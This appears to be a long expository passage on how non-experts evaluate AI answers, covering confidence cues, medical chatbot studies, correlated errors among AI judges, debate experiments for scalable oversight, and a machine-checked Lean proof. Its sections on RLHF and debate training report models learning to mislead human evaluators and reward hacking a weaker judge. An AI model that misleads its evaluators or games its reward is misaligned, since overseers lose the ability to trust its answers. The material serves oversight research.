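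The choice of hospital may matter more than the choice of doctor. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a study of patients admitted with any of five serious conditions, differences between hospitals accounted for 12 percent of the variation in the risk of death and differences between doctors for 5 percent. *Clinical Outcomes, Costs, and Value of Surgery Among Older Patients* compared 13,650 pairs of colon cancer patients, with one patient in each pair treated at a hospital ranked by U.S. News and World Report and the other at an unranked hospital. Within 30 days of surgery, 2.1 percent of patients at ranked hospitals died, compared with 3.7 percent at unranked ones. Among the patients at highest risk, the figures were 7.6 and 11.8 percent.

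A patient facing a major operation can learn more from the hospital's results and how often the surgeon performs the operation than from star ratings or the surgeon's confident manner. Reviews are more useful for choosing a family doctor the patient will see for years, because being listened to is part of what the patient wants, and other patients can judge whether a doctor listens.

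## Experiments in which a non-expert evaluates a single AI adviser

A patient who describes a symptom to a chatbot has fewer indirect cues about whether the advice is right than one who sees a doctor. The chatbot has no medical degree, and even a good average record does little to show whether a particular answer is right. The patient has to judge the answer mostly by its text. Researchers have studied which features of the text people take as signs of accuracy, and whether those features distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

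### Confidence, wording and length

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. These probabilities are a fair guide to whether the answer is right, but users seldom see them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with users' confidence in the answers. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each read a model's answers to 40 academic or trivia questions, with the model's usual explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

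In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own probability was higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59 to 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the academic questions. This error is easier to excuse, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only about half of them right.

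In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their estimates rose with each step up in stated confidence. They also rose with length, from a bare statement of about nine words to explanations of typically 64 to 115 words. But participants who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

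Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. Participants' estimates in these cases were better calibrated and better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. People can evidently use a plain statement of doubt if it accompanies the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Current models don't reliably express doubt in this way. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks, where users most need a warning, but underconfident on the easiest tasks.

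People may not notice subtler expressions of doubt. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to rate 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and rashes. Some replies were worded confidently and others tentatively. The table shows participants' average ratings of how confident the chatbot sounded, on a scale from 1 to 7.

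| Chatbot's advice | Confident wording | Tentative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Inaccurate | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The wording made almost no difference, but participants thought the chatbot sounded less confident when its advice was bad. Their opinion of the advice may have affected how confident they thought it sounded. The tentative replies were also only fairly mildly tentative. In one, the chatbot told a user with a headache and disturbed vision that it was "probably just eye strain", which is much more confident than "I am not sure". The results are weak evidence about tone, because the replies differed in other ways and everyone read them in the same order.

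*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt in words, argues that models should imitate some of the ways people do this. Doctors would be difficult to imitate because they vary widely in how readily they mention doubt.

### Medical advice that is right or wrong

Denecke and Gabarron's participants were fairly good at recognising bad advice. On average, 75 percent agreed that a piece of accurate advice was accurate, and 23 percent agreed that a piece of inaccurate advice was accurate. However, some of the bad advice was crude, such as telling a user to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous. No clinician had checked which replies were accurate.

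Laypeople usually failed to spot the less accurate AI answers in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). Four doctors first rated the accuracy of answers that GPT-3, an early language model, had given to real patients' questions. Then 96 laypeople read some of these answers mixed with doctors' replies from a health website, without knowing which were which. They judged 95 percent of the accurate AI answers valid, 87 percent of the less accurate ones and 81 percent of the doctors' replies.

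Fluency may be part of the reason, because participants found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' replies, some of which were hurried and clumsy. The eight-point gap between accurate and less accurate answers may understate people's ability to tell them apart, because the less accurate group included answers that the doctors had marked only as doubtful. GPT-3 is long out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder for a layperson to spot.

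People can find the same false claim more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an online article. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) reports an experiment in which 405 people in Poland rated the credibility of two true and two false health claims from 1 to 5. One of the false claims was that most people with high blood pressure need no medication. Each participant saw all four claims as either online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts.

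| Format | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format hardly affected ratings of the true claims, but the ChatGPT format raised ratings of the false ones, so participants distinguished true from false claims about half as well as they did with articles. Frequent chatbot users were no better at telling them apart. Participants did even worse with forum posts, which suggests that the conversational format matters more than the AI label, although the forum also showed a username that hinted at medical expertise. The experiment used only four claims, so the size of the gap between formats could easily differ for other topics.

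People in these experiments judged finished answers, but real users have to describe the problem themselves. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they do. In the study, 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and had to name conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches.

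The models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when they were given the full description directly. Participants who used the same models did so less than 35 percent of the time, which was worse than participants without a chatbot. Many had left out important symptoms. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of conversations, but participants often failed to pick it out. Relevant conditions made up 34 percent of the chatbots' suggestions and 39 percent of the conditions in participants' final answers, so participants did only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

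One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some information and used it to test the chatbot's suggestions, which is a much better strategy. The models in this experiment, including GPT-4o, are now well behind the best. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but users may not have become better at choosing among their suggestions.

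### Checking an answer after seeing it

Someone who supervises an AI system usually has more time than a survey participant and can look things up. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments to test whether these advantages are enough for non-experts to evaluate an AI's answers. The questions concerned contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and few participants had any relevant knowledge. The researchers told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on three-quarters of the questions.

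In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Half of them first read arguments a model had written for both answers. Accuracy rose from 55 percent before the conversation to 71 percent after it. The model alone scored 75 percent, so participants would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

Participants were somewhat able to tell when the model was right. On average, they multiplied their odds on its answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who knew only that the model was right three times in four should have multiplied them by 3 every time. Each participant faced one question that the model had answered incorrectly in advance, and 72 of the 192 participants got it right. In 40 of these cases, they had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced the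 answer together by questioning it in different ways. In another 20, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. Catching contradictions won't help when a model defends a wrong answer consistently.

Participants who had read both sides' arguments did better when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

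The second experiment made checking easier. Its 106 participants were freelancers in Britain who had already done a trial version of the task. They worked through 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using AI. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could investigate to check its answer.

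| Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People who saw GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| People who also saw its research questions | 73% |
| People who did research without any AI help | 73% |

The last group had only ten members, whose scores ranged from 50 to 90 percent. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Scores in the other two groups clustered near 75 percent, as one would expect if most participants deferred to GPT-4. The research questions may have failed because they were poor. Experts thought only about 40 percent of them would help a non-expert.

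The most worrying result is that participants were more confident in the AI's answers after 20 minutes of online research than before, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think participants found support for some of the AI's statements and took it as support for the conclusion. For example, a legal answer may state four rules correctly and misapply a fifth. Confirming the first four is no evidence for the conclusion if a wrong answer would have stated them just as accurately.

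Alternatively, the websites participants found may have been misleading in the same way as GPT-4's answer. Comparing participants' confidence with that of people who considered the same questions without seeing the answer would help separate the two explanations.

An experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 had been more encouraging, because people who consulted a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, participants were less often right when they continued the conversation beyond one exchange. Many seem to have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the chatbot's answer otherwise. This strategy is sensible but helps less as models become able to answer nearly every question their users can.

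### Advisers trained on approval

Evaluators' approval shapes language models far more directly than it shapes human experts. If evaluators treat confidence or length as a sign of accuracy, training can make both right and wrong answers more confident or longer.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and evaluators approve 90 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. Right answers are then three times as likely to be approved as wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Training teaches the model to explain its wrong answers more persuasively, and evaluators now approve 60 percent of them. Overall approval rises from 60 to 75 percent, so the training appears to have worked. But the model is still right only half the time, and the likelihood ratio has fallen to 1.5.

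In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models on a reward meant to reflect human approval. They then asked people with limited time to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

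Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding only correct answers. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. This reward removed the incentive to mislead, but on the reading questions it also gave the model no incentive to explain itself well, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

Later work has looked for ways to get both. One approach is to reward a model for solutions that a weaker model can check. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues in which this approach also made solutions easier for people to check in limited time. They also cite a 2025 warning by Jin and colleagues that explanations optimised to sound plausible may mislead users.

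Roger, a critic of such experiments, argued in 2024 that a demanding test should train the models to persuade the evaluators. Recchia and colleagues did not do this, so their evaluators faced a relatively easy version of the problem, but they still did no better than the model alone.

### Whether a second model's agreement helps

A user who doubts one chatbot can ask another, and developers sometimes have several models vote on which of two answers is better. Agreement among models, as among human experts, is strong evidence only if their errors are largely independent.

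Asking the same model again does almost nothing to correct its errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found a median estimated correlation of 1.00, the highest possible value, between a model's errors on repeated attempts. Taking the majority answer from three attempts barely reduced the loss from errors.

Different models also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

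Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what this does to a panel of AI judges that have to pick the better of two responses. They used a standard formula:

equivalent number of independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten independent judges if r is 0, and as one if r is 1.

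| Panel | Average accuracy of each judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models, each prompted in two ways | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The three leading models gave the most accurate verdicts even though they provided the fewest independent opinions, so independence does not make up for lower accuracy. But the models' agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. If two judges are each right 92 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the odds that one judge's verdict is right are 11.5 to 1. The odds rise to about 19 to 1 when the second judge agrees, but they would rise to 132 to 1 if the judges were independent.

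Disagreement would also be a less reliable warning of error. With correlated errors, the second judge would disagree with only about 40 percent of the first judge's errors, compared with 92 percent if their errors were independent.

Other measurements of how often AI models make the same errors vary. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found a weaker pattern, in which pairs of models agreed on a wrong answer only 10 to 12 percentage points more often than expected by chance. Adjusting the vote for shared errors did not make it more accurate.

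Some errors that models seem to share may be mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 3 questions in 100, models that answer all three correctly will be marked wrong on the same three. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key hardly changed the correlation among the small models. Such mistakes could matter more for the leading models, which make few real errors.

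A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer among 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, and the best model was right on 91 percent. At least one model was right on 98 percent, but a user without the answers could not have known which one to believe. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

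Shared errors also distort the scores that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because the judges marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. The judges underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers from those models as wrong. A developer who uses an older model to grade a newer one may therefore underestimate the improvement.

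People are unlikely to correct for all this without help. Experiments cited in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) found that individuals and small groups often treat correlated evidence as independent, much as readers of the repeated economic forecasts did. Someone who consults three chatbots has even less information to work with, because the answers don't show which errors the chatbots share.

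## Experiments in which two AI systems argue before a non-expert judge

A second chatbot may be more useful if it is asked to find mistakes in the first one's answer instead of giving its own. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate*. Their plan resembles the science court, except that the judge needs no scientific training.

### How debate and consultancy work

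In the original design, a debate has four steps:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, in which they defend their own answer or attack the other's.
3. A person reads the debate and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner receives a reward, and the developers use these rewards to train the systems.

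The plan depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, systems trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth, because an opponent would expose a lie.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the claim with prime numbers. Suppose one system says there are 78,600 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them. The opponent asks the system how many are in each half of the range. The two figures must add up to 78,600, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong figure and asks again. After 20 halvings only one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

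A judge working alone can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters the same judge could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which mathematicians think is much larger. But real arguments don't always divide neatly into parts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier debates about physics in which one side made a long argument for a wrong answer, and the other side knew there was an error but couldn't say where. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) proposes a theoretical version of debate to deal with this problem.

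In the original design, both systems may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Most experimenters instead assign the right answer to one system and a wrong answer to the other, then measure how often judges choose the right answer.

These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. Because the researchers assign the answer at random, the adviser's support for it is no evidence that it is right, and the judge can learn only from what the adviser says. This is deliberately a worst case. An ordinary chatbot is right much more than half the time on most questions, so a debate that beats consultancy may still do worse than accepting a chatbot's answers.

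### Early experiments with a hidden text

In experiments from 2022 to 2024, debate helped mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, found that judges who could skim the passage did no better with arguments for both answers than without them.

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, except for short quotations that the debaters chose to show and the software marked as genuine. When people argued, judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies. When GPT-4 argued, they were right 78 percent of the time after debates and 80 percent after consultancies, so debate had no advantage.

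*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also hid a text from the judges, but used AI debaters. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not do significantly better than having the judge model answer alone, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

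Hiding a text from the judge but not the debaters makes the judge's task easier in one respect, because a debater can sometimes settle the question by quoting the right sentence. The toxicologists at Sommer's trial had no sentence they could quote to show the jury how arsenic spreads through a body.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. The 507 human judges considered claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn.

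Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound or that they have not. They then chose between two more specific claims, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded exploratory research and gave up. After reading a debate about the specific claims, participants chose again.

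The researchers used the general question to recruit roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken beliefs. When one group was too large, they removed some of its responses at random. Debate could hardly have helped if nearly everyone had started with the right answer. But if nearly everyone had started with the wrong one, even a confusing debate would have seemed to help, because people who answer at random are right half the time.

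| Format | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but it looks larger than it is because these 92 people started below 50 percent accuracy. If they had ignored the debate and flipped a coin, their accuracy would have risen to about 50 percent, and that rise alone is half the gain. Their final accuracy of 57.6 percent is not reliably better than guessing.

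The evidence is stronger when two other groups from the experiment are included, who read debates in the same way before discussing them with others. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 percent before any discussion. If they had been guessing, a result at least this far from 50 percent would occur in only about 2 of 1,000 experiments.

In the first debate group, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent among people whose general belief was mistaken, and from 62 to 70 percent among those whose general belief was correct. Debate seems to have helped people who started with the wrong idea, but they were still wrong more often than right. These subgroups are small, and neither change is statistically reliable by itself.

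Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. After debates, confidence was a somewhat useful guide to accuracy. Judges who were at least 75 percent confident were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all the judges in that analysis.

### Debates about COVID-19

People had weak opinions about most of the topics in that experiment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which opinions are stronger. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, with help from either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The AI systems could cite reference sources, and the participants could ask them questions.

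Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. Over 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

The sceptics began almost as accurate as people with mainstream beliefs (62 versus 64 percent before debates), perhaps because a general attitude to COVID-19 doesn't help much in judging a detailed claim. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Consultancy raised the sceptics' accuracy by 5 points but lowered the mainstream group's by more than 7. Debate therefore had a large advantage over consultancy for the mainstream group, but for sceptics the advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

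Readers can use the published figures for both experiments to calculate how often judges abandoned right and wrong answers. A judge who is good at telling right answers from wrong ones should abandon the wrong ones much more often.

| Experiment and format | Switched after starting with the right answer | Switched after starting with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 11% | 35% |
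| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 15% | 45% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 31% | 46% |

The table includes only the 92 people in the first debate group from the experiment by Carro and colleagues. In both experiments, judges who started with a wrong answer corrected it no more often after a debate than after a consultancy. Debate mainly helped judges who started with the right answer to keep it. When a consultant argued for a false claim, nobody argued against it, and many judges who had been right switched to the wrong answer. The size of debate's advantage therefore depends on how often the consultant is wrong. If the consultant had been right nine times in ten, far fewer judges would have heard an unopposed argument for a false claim.

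Rahman and colleagues also measured judges' calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. If they had said 50 percent every time, they would have scored 0.25, which is better than they did after consultancies.

### Juries of several judges

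Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They formed 72 artificial groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent.

The weighted vote had the highest accuracy of any method tried with people, but it beat the simple majority by only two groups out of 72. Most of the benefit came from combining votes at all. If three judges are each right 59 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 63 percent of the time, close to the observed accuracy.

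In another condition, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Discussion did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Deliberation helped mock jurors more when a lawyer had given them specific flaws to point out to one another.

Voting does not correct mistakes that most judges share. Irving and colleagues worried about one such mistake, accepting an argument because its conclusion is familiar. A debater that learned of a shared weakness could exploit it. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, which shows that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and suggests that more varied juries might reduce the risk.

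Experiments with panels of AI judges give some support to the idea that more varied panels judge more accurately. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell slightly, from 51 to 48 percent. When the seven judges came from several different models, accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer about twice as often as a wrong one (17 versus 9 percent). The mixed panels also had varied fictional backgrounds, so the mix of models may not be the only reason for the improvement. Carro and colleagues did not test whether more varied juries of people do better.

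### Why weaker AI judges did not gain reliably

Developers would like AI models to judge debates because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues therefore gave the same debates to models that were weaker than the debaters. These are their results when nobody had told the models what to believe:

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
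| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, are statistically reliable. Most of the models already knew most of the answers, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. A good argument for the wrong answer can also mislead a judge that already has the right one, and small models may be too weak to tell which argument is better. Debate improved the human judges more than the models, but all the larger models were still more accurate after a debate than the humans were.

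The researchers created judges that started out wrong by instructing models to hold a mistaken general belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13 to 8 percent correct, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4 to 20 percent. These results are difficult to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its wrong answer may just have been playing its assigned role.

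Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time after debates about COVID-19, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges.

### Debate as a training signal

A judge used to train a model has to reward good work and withhold rewards from bad work, which takes more than choosing between two answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles, whose solutions a computer can check. One model proposed a solution. A second, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was right.

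Their version of consultancy was fairer than the usual one, because the proposer defended its own solution instead of an assigned answer. Debate still did better in three of the five pairs of models they tested. In those three, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected hardly changed. The critic therefore helped the judge tell right solutions from wrong ones, and didn't just make it more sceptical.

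In the other two pairs, debate made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found that the critics in these pairs were no better than the judges at recognising wrong solutions. The judges also did less checking of their own. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed for one pair, the judge worked through the problem itself 67 to 82 percent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 percent of the time with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the other two models had written. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible, because a criticism helps only if it raises something the judge missed and the judge looks into it.

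After the critic's first statement, further rounds of argument added almost nothing. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also suggests that rebuttals contribute less to debate's benefit than hearing both sides does. On its harder questions, judges were right 56.7 percent of the time with a single consultant, 62.0 percent with a separate consultant for each answer, and 65.7 percent after a debate. Adding the second consultant therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement.

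In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a judge's verdicts, which Elasky and colleagues did not do. The tasks were mathematics problems, and the judge was a weaker Gemini model. When the judge saw only the solutions, its scores rose during training while the solutions got worse. The trained model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. When a critic also argued against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

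At its best, the model trained with debate solved 74.7 percent of new problems, compared with 72.6 percent without debate and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded only correct answers. Its accuracy also did not fall as training continued. This second result is more useful because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

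Debate worked this well only after Kenton and colleagues limited critics to 150 words. In early trials, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. But the limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. People also had more confidence in a chatbot's answers when the explanations were longer, so human judges might need a similar limit.

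### Debaters and opposing expert witnesses

In the experiment by Levett and Kovera, an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of both sound and flawed research. Debate worked better in the experiments with human judges, who abandoned wrong answers about three times as often as right ones. The rules and the way researchers measured success are more likely to explain this difference than the use of AI debaters, since human debaters in the experiment by Michael and colleagues did at least as well as GPT-4.

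The judge of a debate knows that one of two answers is right and has to choose between them, so doubting both debaters doesn't help. A juror who doubts both experts can still decide based on the burden of proof or other evidence. Verdicts in mock trials also depend on much more than the quality of one study, so they may not show everything jurors learned from an opposing expert.

Debaters in some experiments could also prove part of what they said. Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment could trust every quotation, and they reached 84 percent accuracy. Judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment had nothing comparable, and only 59 percent of them were right after reading a debate. The comparison is loose because the questions were different, but it fits Irving and colleagues' theoretical point that debate is useless if the debaters can lie about the evidence they reveal, just as nobody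 can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

Practice may also matter. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every debate, so the judges, unlike jurors, could learn from their mistakes. In a third of the debates they judged wrongly, the judges had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before the other side could reply.

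Finally, AI debaters may have been bad at defending wrong answers. Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13 percent of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may partly explain this. If judges choose the right answer partly because the false side argues badly, debate could become less reliable as systems get better at defending falsehoods. Honest debaters would also get better at exposing those falsehoods, and this effect can be larger, as suggested by the 2024 experiment in which more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But those debaters improved mainly by choosing the most persuasive of several drafts, which is a much weaker test than training them to find whatever arguments work best on human judges.

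## Cases from 2026: how people checked AI results they could not have produced

Researchers can score a debate because they already know the right answer. In 2026, AI systems produced results that nobody could look up and very few people could follow. People still checked some of them without relying on how convincing the system sounded or who had built it. Mathematicians had computers check a proof, a group of cryptographers assessed a new attack on encryption, and forecasters compared an AI model's predictions with the hurricanes' actual paths.

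### A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2, apart from a known series of exceptions. The function is closely tied to the spacing of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

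Nobody had to read the whole proof, because Alpöge and Claude had written it in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel checks the steps one at a time. If earlier steps establish A and that A implies B, the kernel accepts B. It rejects any step that the rules don't allow, even one that a mathematician would find obvious. Confident wording and long explanations, which sway human readers, don't affect its result.

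But the kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A line of Lean code looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But in Lean a, b and c can be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone mistyped the condition on n so that no number could meet it, the statement would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a very short proof.

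In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code. In about 38 of them, Buzzard writes on Xena, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have believed that the computer had confirmed the main theorem.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because its formal statement takes one line in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Specialists had vetted that line. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described their work on it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof existed, so they could not have shaped it to suit the proof. Other theorems rely on many more definitions. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous result in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of them, and Buzzard had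 not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones.

Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged his checks at MIT on the day of the release:

| Check | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|
| All the files compile without errors | 16:43 |
| Lean's kernel accepts every file | about 18:17 |
| nanoda, a separately written checker, accepts the whole proof | 19:05 |
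| con-leche, another checker, accepts the proof and confirms that it proves the intended statements | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, another checker, accepts every file | about 21:55 |

Some slower checks were still running that evening. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same exported proof, and two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's version exactly.

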